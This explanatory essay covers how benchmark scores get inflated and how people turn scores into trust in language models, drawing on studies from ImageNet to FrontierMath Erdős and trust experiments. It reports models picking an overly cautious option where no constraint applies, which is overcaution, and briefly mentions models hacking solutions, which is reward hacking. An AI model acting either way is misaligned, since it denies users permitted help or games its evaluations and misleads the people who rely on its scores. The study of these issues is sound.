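All ten models tested scored 4 to 11 points higher on the questions with a constraint than on the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the constrained questions but fourth on the pairs. Every model chose the cautious option much more often when the constraint applied, so the models were not just choosing it by default. Bias toward that option inflated their scores, but by less than a benchmark with only one version of each question would have allowed.

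The human figures are somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep. A bias towards caution can be sensible. Driving 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little fuel, but walking to the car wash without the car means having to go back. A user might prefer a model with this bias, but its score would still be a misleading measure of whether it notices constraints.

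Models also still make the original mistake. When an object had to be at the destination, as with the car, the ten models chose the cautious option 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of constraint. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they said "drive" only 46% of the time.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking. The preference weakened as the distance grew, so distance influenced the choice even though the car always had to be there. At 100 metres, six of the seven models preferred walking. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving, but it also favoured walking only slightly for a trip to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so its correct answer probably owed much to a generally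 weak preference for walking.

One-sided scoring can also make an instruction seem to improve a model's answers when it doesn't. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering. On an earlier, less strictly written set of 500 prompts, the share it answered correctly in all ten attempts rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same instruction barely changed its answers where a constraint applied, but made it choose the cautious option 5 percentage points more often where none applied. Of the twelve combinations of model and instruction they had planned to test, only one produced a statistically reliable improvement, and it was small.

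An AI grader can introduce the same bias. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a marking guide that stated the constraint and asked it to grade answers to both versions of the questions. On the version without the constraint, the grader marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. When the guide contained only the question, the right answer and the model's response, it graded all 480 responses in the sample correctly.

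## How much of a rise in scores is real progress?

Inflated scores can still rise because models have become more skilled. Suppose cues add ten points to every model's score on a test. If a new model scores five points more than its predecessor, all five may come from greater skill, even though both scores are too high. To judge a rise, researchers have to compare models, preferably on questions that none of the developers had seen. Several such comparisons suggest that much of the progress was real and that critics have sometimes understated it.

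### Old models, new photographs

For about a decade, image recognition researchers competed on the same public test pictures from ImageNet. Each time they kept the version of a system that scored best, they may have fitted it a little more closely to those particular pictures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a second set of 10,000 photographs. The new pictures came from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that the original team had used, and had similar upload dates. Paid online workers picked out the pictures that fit each label, following nearly the same instructions as the original workers had.

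Every model did worse, most of them by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order:

| Model | Original test | New test | Rank, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1, 3 |
| NASNet-A-large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4, 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21, 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43, 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64, 64 |

A straight line fits the results well:

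new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%.

On this line, a model that led another by 10 points on the old pictures leads it by about 11 on the new ones. If the later models had only adapted to the old pictures, their lead should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, with a slope of 1.69.

Recht and colleagues had more trouble explaining why accuracy fell. With 10,000 pictures, chance could account for only about one point. Their leading hypothesis is that the new pictures differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones. To show how much this can matter, they made three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, choosing pictures by how many workers had agreed that the label fit. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set with the least agreement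 and 2.1 points higher on the set with the most. The difference between those two sets is about as large as the spread in accuracy among nearly all the neural networks they tested. But workers agreed slightly less often on the original pictures (71%) than on the new set with the least agreement (73%), so agreement alone doesn't explain why that set was harder. Recht and colleagues also concede that adaptation to the old test might have inflated every model's score by the same amount.

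A simple model shows why harder pictures would leave the order unchanged. Give each network a skill s, and let the difficulty of the pictures follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Expected accuracy is then

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ converts a position on a standard bell curve into the share of the curve below it. Harder pictures raise μ for every network alike, so none of them change places. If the number inside Φ drops by 0.33, accuracies of 82.9% and 56.5% become about 73% and 43%, close to what PNASNet-large and AlexNet actually scored. In this example the better network loses fewer points although the pictures became harder by the same amount for both. A slope above 1 is therefore weak evidence that newer networks cope better with change, which is how Recht and colleagues read it. They offer the bell-curve model only as an illustration.

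The old ranking was reliable for choosing between two of these networks if the gap between their scores was wide, but not for separating the top few. Anyone who used the old score to estimate an error rate would have expected PNASNet-large to mislabel 17 pictures in 100, but it mislabelled 28.

The stable order also doesn't show that the networks had learned the intended rules. Recht and colleagues copied the original procedure, so their set is close to a matched test. Cows presumably stand on grass in both sets, so a network could use the grass to identify them in either. D'Amour and colleagues compared 100 copies of BERT and found that their order on a shifted test was almost unrelated to their order on the matched one. However, the copies' scores on the matched test were within a point of each other, whereas the ImageNet models' scores ranged from 21% to 83%.

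### Why benchmarks worked anyway

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt uses results like these to defend benchmarks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) reviews the usual complaints, for example that benchmarks invite gaming and that models exploit quirks in the data. In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts these complaints but still calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Image recognition advanced even though researchers ignored statisticians' advice to lock test sets away, and instead put them online and reused them for years.

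His explanation is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though accuracies do not. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that is similar to ImageNet in size but otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This result is more direct evidence for a researcher choosing a design than for a customer choosing a finished model, because the customer doesn't retrain the model.

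A shared test can also show a lack of progress. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the American defence research agency. The leading AI systems failed to beat simple statistical methods on it, which contributed to a long slump in funding.

It is harder to establish whether benchmarks caused the later progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) borrows Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the custom that a new method has to beat the best previous score on a relevant benchmark. Nearly the whole field followed this rule, so nobody can compare it with a similar field that didn't follow it. Hardt calls the success of benchmarks more an observation made in hindsight than a scientific lesson.

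Hardt modifies the argument for large language models. The ImageNet networks had all trained on the same pictures, but language models learn from different collections of web text, and one may have seen far more material resembling the test. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. He suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before testing, so that all are equally prepared.

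He is also concerned about benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, because adding a weak model can reverse the order of the leaders. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two and loses on the third, so A leads with an average of 1.33 against 1.67. Two weaker models then join the ranking, finishing behind both leaders on the first two tasks and between B and A on the third. A's places are now 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B's are 2, 2 and 1, still an average of 1.67. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

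For the newest models, even a clear improvement can be difficult to measure. METR, a research group in Berkeley, estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model is likely to fail at it. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, compared with about 6 for the previous leader, GPT-5.2. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Lee concludes that the new model is better than earlier ones, but that nobody can say by how much, or whether progress sped up. The interval also includes values below GPT-5.2's estimate, so on its own it doesn't even establish which of the two models is better. Comparing them directly on the same tasks would give stronger evidence than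 comparing their estimates.

### Underclaiming

Critics of inflated scores can make the opposite mistake. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, collects cases in which language researchers implied that the best current systems were much weaker than they were. His first example is the 2017 experiment that added distracting sentences to SQuAD paragraphs. Papers published years later cited it as a finding about "current" systems, but newer models had already improved a great deal on the same test:

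| Model (F1) | Ordinary SQuAD | First distractor set | Second distractor set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, 2017 | 81% | 39% | 50% |
| BERT, 2018 | 87% | 64% | 72% |
| XLNet, 2019 | 89% | 69% | 77% |

Between 2017 and 2019, the ordinary score rose by 8 points and the scores on the two distractor sets rose by 30 and 27. If the models had only become better at matching nearby words, the distractors should have kept misleading them. The rise in the ordinary score therefore reflected real improvement, but understated it. But XLNet still scored 20 points lower on the first distractor set than on the ordinary test, so its ordinary score remained a poor guide to how it would handle misleading text.

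Delays in analysing models make the problem worse. Bowman randomly sampled ten of the papers on language model analysis at a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. Because careful analysis takes time, a reader who surveys the literature will compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while the later DeBERTa scored 96%.

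Bowman's warning applies to much of the evidence about shortcuts, since the most thorough experiments tested BERT. Later models did much better on HANS, though GPT-4 still failed parts of it in 2023. The newest versions of several model families also hack fewer solutions than their predecessors. A failure in an old model is a reason to test a new one for the same weakness, but the new model may or may not have it.

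Bowman also criticises conclusions drawn from adversarial test sets, whose makers keep only the questions that some chosen model gets wrong. That model scores 0% by construction. Suppose three models each answer 95% of ordinary questions correctly, and a test consists entirely of the first model's errors. If the second model gets half of those questions wrong too, it scores 50%. If the third model's errors are unrelated to the first's, it scores 95%. All three are equally accurate on ordinary questions, so their scores on this test mostly measure how many of the first model's mistakes they share. People also often disagree about the right answer to a language question, so someone could build a set on which a careful human would score zero, as Bowman notes.

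One of Bowman's targets is the evidence behind *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which the paper describes as coming from careful removal of spurious cues. According to Bowman, some of it came from using weak models to filter the data, which can lower scores by an arbitrary amount. Gururangan and colleagues' hard set has a milder form of this problem, since they also chose items that a classifier got wrong. HANS does not have this problem, because McCoy and colleagues wrote its sentence patterns to contradict rules they had stated in advance.

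Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. He accepts that hype is real and probably worse in company publicity than in research papers. But an operator who sees a system doing its job every day has little reason to believe researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their warnings about bias too, even if those are correct. *Benchmarking Culture*, a post on Recht's blog argmin, goes further and says that papers declaring something unpredictable are invalid, because somebody will soon change the setup slightly and prove them wrong.

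Forecasts are another check on pessimism, because experts make them before they know the results. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects expert predictions about AI, has found that its median expert appears to underestimate progress. This counts against the idea that experts are generally swayed by hype. But to the extent that progress here means benchmark results, inflated scores would exceed a forecast just as easily as accurate ones.

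### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who is tired may garble a sentence without having forgotten any grammar. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. A machine may have a skill but fail a test of it because of the test's format. Conversely, shortcuts let a model perform well without the competence.

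A model's defenders could blame any failure on the test's format. That explanation is useful only if it predicts that the model will succeed when the format changes but the required skill stays the same. It doesn't meet this standard for BERT's failure on HANS, because BERT passed only after McCoy and colleagues retrained it on similar examples.

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains why a test that accepts only proofs in Lean may understate what a model can do in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. An OpenAI model recently resolved the unit distance problem, a famous question about points in the plane, with an ordinary proof of 18 pages. The Lean translation, made by others, took 1.2 million lines of code. The written proof could cite a deep theorem that the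 translators had to prove from scratch. Epoch AI chose a Lean-only test anyway because of what it rules out.

### Problems that nobody had solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of them still open. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turns 68 of the open conjectures into a benchmark. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a list of Erdős's problems, chose those he thought most interesting and difficult, and required that a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with no internet access and a limit of $300 of computation and 72 hours.

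GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that Adamczewski and Bloom tested before its release, solved 2 of the 68 open problems. It proved one conjecture for $247 and disproved another for $218. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 had scored 88% on the hardest tier of Epoch AI's earlier mathematics benchmark, where Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had been below 10% at the start of 2026. So Fable 5 did well on very hard questions with known answers but solved none of these open problems within the budget.

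Astra cannot have remembered a published solution if none existed, and mathematicians knew of none in August 2026. It also couldn't work backwards from a reference answer or guess a plausible one, because the checker accepts only a complete proof. The design also addresses the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that, with earlier AI results in mathematics, companies announced their successes but not their failures, so nobody knew how many problems the models had attempted. In this test, the number attempted is known to be 68.

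Even when a proof passes the Lean check, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the real problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains in a report on other AI proofs. In this set, 50 statements came from an existing public collection. Epoch AI had to formalise the other 18 with AI, and Bloom reviewed them.

The test also doesn't show that the solutions contain new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famous problem may be solvable with a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure and had solutions of this kind. But mathematicians routinely combine known techniques, and this had mostly failed for decades on the problems Bloom picked.

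With only two successes, Astra's score of 2.9% on 68 problems is imprecise, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A model with a 3% chance of solving each problem would fail all 68 about one time in eight, so the zeros don't prove that the other four models were incapable. Repeated attempts rule out a lucky run for Astra, which solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four.

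With larger budgets, Astra also solved three more problems, including the first on Bloom's list, one dating from 1931. The task is to find n whole numbers such that every selection from them has a different sum. Powers of two work, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 for n = 4. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for suitable n, the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ. It had already found a disproof in the benchmark run, but that result didn't count because it cost $405.

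All these attempts cost over $220,000 in total, and 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other problems produced nothing. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such results in research mathematics an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions. They don't establish how often it does so, and in September, at $300 per attempt, the rate was about one problem in 34. The benchmark also tests whether a model can solve problems that mathematicians have already posed, but for some mathematicians, finding the right question is the harder part of research.

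The set will become less useful as solutions appear. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The solutions don't count towards any model's score, and future models may learn them in training. Epoch AI can remove solved problems when it tests such models, but the comparisons will then rest on fewer problems.

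### Estimating capability from many benchmarks

Open problems are so hard that most models score zero, so they reveal little about progress among ordinary models. For those, researchers can look for what many imperfect benchmarks have in common. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, starts from factor analysis, the method psychologists use to infer personality traits from questionnaires. For each language model, it assumes

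x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of the model's benchmark scores and f is a shorter list of underlying capabilities. The table L records how strongly each capability affects each benchmark. The errors e cover anything specific to one benchmark, such as wrong answer labels or contamination of that test alone.

As in Desai and colleagues' study, two valid mathematics benchmarks should have more in common with each other than with a history quiz.

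Kearns argues that earlier studies had trouble separating capabilities because they did not account for model size. One analysed 591 models and found a single general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation in scores. Another analysed 29 models and found a factor its researchers labelled "comprehension", which correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of weights. Larger models tend to do better at everything, so a factor that seems to be a skill may largely reflect model size.

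A made-up case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose scores on two benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.8 with size, and 0.73 with each other. Size alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between them. Among models of the same size, the remaining correlation is

(0.73 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64) = 0.25.

Most of the apparent agreement between the two benchmarks came from including both small and large models.

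Computer scientists have a different method, which builds on scaling laws, the regular improvement of language models as developers increase their size and training. It treats a model's capabilities s as a function of the computation c used in training, with constants t and v for each family of models, and then predicts a benchmark score b from the capabilities:

s ≈ t log(c) + v, and b ≈ σ(β·s + α).

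The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1, and β and α are constants for each benchmark. This method accounts for scale, but it has no error term like e. Quirks of the benchmarks can therefore end up in the estimated capabilities, which then predict scores on new benchmarks less well.

Kearns combines the two in the structured capabilities model, which assumes that an AI model's size influences its capabilities, that those capabilities influence its scores, and that each score may contain measurement error. He fitted all three models to a large sample of results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public record of benchmark scores. His model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, and the dominant factor that had seemed to stand for size disappeared. His model also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately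 than the scaling-law method, which suggests that the capabilities it found don't only reflect quirks of the original benchmarks.

Gains that come from size can still be real, since a larger model may be better at both mathematics and history. Separating out size requires knowing how large each model is, which developers of the leading commercial models usually don't publish.

The error term also misses some kinds of score inflation, because it covers only what is specific to one benchmark. Chandak and colleagues found that a small model could learn to pick right answers on several multiple-choice tests from the options alone. A model that used this shortcut would gain points on all of those tests, and the shortcut could show up in the statistics as a capability.

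## How do people turn scores into trust?

Most people who choose a language model don't study its benchmark results in detail. They read or hear about a percentage, try the model on a few questions, and then decide whether to use it. How well this works depends on how closely their trust matches what the model can do on their tasks.

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on a system's output, and it doesn't always match trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and a clerk may follow software he distrusts because his employer insists.

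Trust is calibrated when it matches a system's capabilities. Too much trust leads to misuse. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

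People who trust a system about the right amount overall may still trust it too much in some cases and too little in others. Lee and See therefore also consider specificity, which is how closely people's trust follows the capability of each function, or the system's performance from moment to moment. A person's trust has low specificity if they trust a model equally for translation and arithmetic although it is much better at one of them. An average score over many tasks doesn't help that person correct this.

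*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) also requires warranted trust to be caused by the system's trustworthiness, so that a change in the system's real ability would change how much people trust it. Suppose doctors trust a diagnostic program because it has a polished interface. They would trust it just as much if its maker replaced the underlying model with a worse one, so their trust is unwarranted. It would be unwarranted even if the program happened to be excellent, although in that case nobody would come to harm.

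Jacovi and colleagues describe trust based on test results as trust in the evaluation scheme. This trust is warranted only if the evaluation is trustworthy too. If a model scores higher because it has learned a new spurious cue, people who follow the score will trust the model more, even though its skill hasn't changed.

### When does it pay to rely on a model?

How much accuracy a user needs depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains 1, acting on a wrong answer costs 4, and leaving the question alone is worth 0. If the model is right with probability p, acting on every answer without checking is worth, on average,

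p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4.

The expected gain per answer is zero when p is 0.8, so relying on the model without checking its answers helps the user only if the model is right more than 80% of the time. At an advertised accuracy of 90%, the user expects to gain 0.5 per answer. If the real accuracy on the user's questions is 70%, the user loses 0.5 per answer on average. Over 1,000 answers, the user loses 500 instead of gaining the expected 500.

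If a mistake does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, a user benefits on average from relying on an answer only when its probability of being right is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when the harm equals the benefit and 99% when the harm is 99 times as large.

She could also check the answers. Suppose checking lowers the value of each answer by 0.5 but catches every mistake, so she never acts on a wrong one. Each answer is then worth p − 0.5.

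| What the user does | Value per answer at 90% accuracy | Value per answer at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on every answer | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Checks every answer first | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Doesn't use the model | 0 | 0 |

A user who believes the advertised 90% will sensibly skip the checks. If the real figure is 70%, she loses 0.5 per answer when she could have gained 0.2 by checking. The model is still useful at 70%, but only with the checks that the inflated score led her to skip.

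### The accuracy people hear about and the accuracy they see

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested whether people follow a model more when they hear it is more accurate. They recruited 1,994 American workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker read descriptions of 40 real speed dates. For each one, they predicted whether one person would want to see the other again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

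Some workers were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of speed daters. Everyone saw the same predictions. To do this without lying, the researchers built four models that had those accuracies on 500 other speed daters but made identical predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment. Any difference in how often people followed the model must therefore have come from what they were told about its accuracy.

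After judging 20 dates, the workers saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. They then judged the other 20. Yin and colleagues measured how often workers who had disagreed with the model switched to its answer.

People switched more often when the stated accuracy was higher. Before the feedback, the main difference was between workers who were told the accuracy was 90% or 95% and those who were told 60%, 70% or nothing. The stated figure accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switching, so other differences between people mattered much more. After the feedback, it still had an effect but accounted for only 1.4%. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct final answer, given to half of the workers, made no detectable difference. But the bonus came to at most $4, so this result can't show how people would behave if a mistake could harm them, as when a patient consults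 a chatbot.

It can be rational to keep believing a stated accuracy after seeing the model's real results, because 20 predictions are a small sample. With 80% of them right, the standard error is about 9 points, so the model's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from the low 60s to the high 90s. An accuracy of 90% measured on 500 people has a standard error of only 1.3 points, and it is the better evidence if those 500 resemble the people whose dates the worker is judging. But the worker can't confirm that they do, just as a user can't tell whether a benchmark's questions resemble her own.

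Yin and colleagues then varied the accuracy that people saw. In an experiment with 757 new workers, the stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the accuracy on the feedback screen was 55% or 100%. Workers who saw the model get everything right still followed it more if they had read the higher figure. For those who saw 55%, or 11 right out of 20, the researchers no longer detected an effect of the stated figure. It was reasonable to disregard a stated accuracy of 90% after seeing that result, because a model that accurate would score 11 or lower in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 20.

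In the last experiment, 1,042 workers read that the model's accuracy was 50% or 90%, and saw it get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. They all received the same predictions for the remaining dates. Workers followed the model more when they had seen it do better, whichever accuracy they had read. But this time the stated accuracy also affected the workers who had seen the model get only 55% right. Yin and colleagues suspect that the effect reappeared because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%. If so, an advertised accuracy can still have some influence after people see strong evidence against it.

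These workers received a figure for exactly the task they were doing. Someone who reads that a model scored 90% on a benchmark of professional exam questions and then asks it about a rental contract has to generalize much further. The experiments do not measure how people do this, so the claim that published benchmark scores raise public trust is an inference from them. Most users also never get a feedback screen, so those who can't check the answers themselves remain in the position of the workers in the first half of the experiment, when the stated figure mattered most.

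### From one answer to the next

People also form beliefs about a model by trying it out. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two sets of benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

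For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. For example, a right answer about a television sitcom gives them little evidence about whether a model can do arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used it to choose more such pairs as the survey went on. On new pairs, the final version scored 0.81 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) at separating those that changed most people's estimates from those that didn't. People's generalisations therefore follow patterns that a program can learn.

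According to these predictions, people are more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). They also consider difficulty. People do not conclude that a model can do advanced chemistry because it can answer an easy question about colours, but they are more likely to change their view of its chemistry if it gets the easy question wrong.

People might reasonably judge another person this way, but a language model's skills may not be arranged like a person's. In one of the study's examples, Llama 2 correctly tracked the positions of three people in a football team as they traded places, then failed a nearly identical problem. In another, it correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two short scenarios described something clearly wrong. In both cases, people who had seen the right answer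 became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

A better model can therefore bring worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do arithmetic. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of these three types, with the same gains and losses as before. She soon notices that the weaker model can only do arithmetic, so she uses it only for that and gains 100. When she sees the stronger model solve a hard calculus problem, she assumes it can do all mathematics and uses it for all 300 questions. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong, so she ends up with 200 − 400 = −200.

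To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would have. Let b be a person's predicted confidence that the model will answer a question correctly, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score for that question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where α sets how much mistakes matter. The researchers average this over pairs of questions and divide by the highest average the model could have reached. A user with a given α should rely on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). This is the threshold from the payoff example, where α was 4. Four of the eight models show the pattern:

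| Threshold | Alpaca 7B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when the penalty for mistakes was small and the worst when it was very large. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the most capable models. The evidence for this is weaker than for the rest of the study. GPT-4 still led at a threshold of 90%, so it would probably also lead at the 80% threshold in the payoff example. At 99%, it was only 0.013 behind Alpaca, a much smaller model, in a sample of 500 pairs. The beliefs were also BERT's predictions, not people's own answers.

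When α is very large, right answers hardly affect the score, which depends almost entirely on how confident people were about the questions the model got wrong. Dividing by each model's own maximum removes most of the credit for making fewer mistakes. The scores at 99% therefore suggest that people would be slightly more likely to expect a right answer where GPT-4 was wrong than where Alpaca was wrong, but they don't show that people would lose more in total by using GPT-4.

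### Confident wording

Users can also judge an answer by how sure it sounds. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, began by measuring how often confident answers are wrong. They gave three models from 2024, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, multiple-choice questions from MMLU translated into several languages, and asked for phrases such as "I think it's" or "I'm 100% sure it is" in the answers. Paid annotators sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak, moderate and strong expressions of certainty, and classifiers trained on their judgements sorted the phrases from the Llama models.

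A separate experiment tested 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person answered 30 hard geography questions in the non-English language and 30 in English. They saw only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. This isolates the effect of the wording, though real users would also see the answer and could judge whether it was plausible.

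| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when it used strong wording | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B was wrong when it used strong wording | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| Estimated risk for GPT-4o | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Estimated risk for Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

Rathi and colleagues multiplied the reliance rate by the error rate to estimate the chance that a person relies on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. They did not observe this risk directly, and the two rates come from different sets of questions. The calculation also assumes that people rely on strongly worded answers equally often whether the answers are right or wrong. Some of the highest risk estimates may reflect a model that could hardly do the test. Llama 3.1 8B answered 23% of the German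 questions correctly overall, about what guessing would give.

The Japanese results show why making a model hedge more isn't enough. GPT-4o used mostly weak expressions in Japanese, as Japanese speakers tend to do. But the same participants relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, apparently because they took the Japanese hedges to be ordinary politeness or habit.

Whether people rely too much on strong wording depends on the model and on the cost of a mistake. With the earlier payoffs, GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers would be worth acting on, because 89% of them were right. Only 62% of Llama 3.1 8B's were right, so acting on them would lose about 0.9 per answer. Users can't tell the two apart from the wording alone. People seem to rely even more on plain answers with no expression of certainty, which language models usually give unless someone asks for more.

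### Why shortcuts make trust hard to calibrate

People might cope with an unreliable model if they knew when it would fail. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trusting a model to be correct doesn't require high overall accuracy. Suppose a model is right only half the time, but users learn from an explanation that it is usually right about one group of people and usually wrong about another. They can then rely on it for the first group, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

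When a model relies on a shortcut, users have trouble finding the pattern in its errors. The errors cluster where the cue misleads, but users often would not think to look at the cue, such as the ruler in a photograph of a skin tumour. A person who tries the model on typical cases will mostly see it succeed, because the cue usually works there.

A hypothetical model answers every question by following a cue, so it is right only when the cue works. The cue fails on 10% of the questions in a matched test and 30% of the questions in use, so accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. With the earlier payoffs, a user who acts on every answer loses 0.5 per question on average. If she could recognise the questions on which the cue fails and skip them, she would gain 0.7 per question on average, counting the skipped ones. If she first tests the model on ten questions like those in the benchmark, she has about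 a one in three chance of seeing no mistakes (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

The model's own confidence may not warn her either. Many models attach a probability to each answer. Researchers call these probabilities calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

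ECE = Σ (group size / number of answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose the made-up model gives every answer with 90% confidence. On the matched test its accuracy is also 90%, so its calibration error is zero. In use its accuracy is 70%, so its calibration error is 0.2. The test error was zero only because the cue failed there exactly as often as the model's confidence implied.

To look for this problem in real models, Bihani and Rayz trained five language models, including BERT, on eight tasks that required sorting texts into categories (*The Reliability Paradox*, 2025). They counted an answer as cued by a shortcut if one of the three words that most influenced it was among the 5% of words most strongly associated with that category in the data. On news articles, 92% to 97% of the models' answers met this definition, yet every model had a calibration error of just 0.01. On a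 test of whether sentences are grammatical, BERT had the highest share of such answers (67%) and the lowest calibration error (0.11), while DeBERTa had a lower share (54%) and a higher error (0.22).

Bihani and Rayz conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their results don't show this on every task. When models had to sort questions by type, BERT again had the highest share of cued answers (97%), but it also had by far the worst calibration error (0.39). Their definition of a cue also includes words that a competent reader would use, such as "awesome" in a positive review, so the shares overstate how often a model used a cue that would fail elsewhere. The news results do support a weaker claim, that a model can have a low calibration error and still rely heavily on cues.

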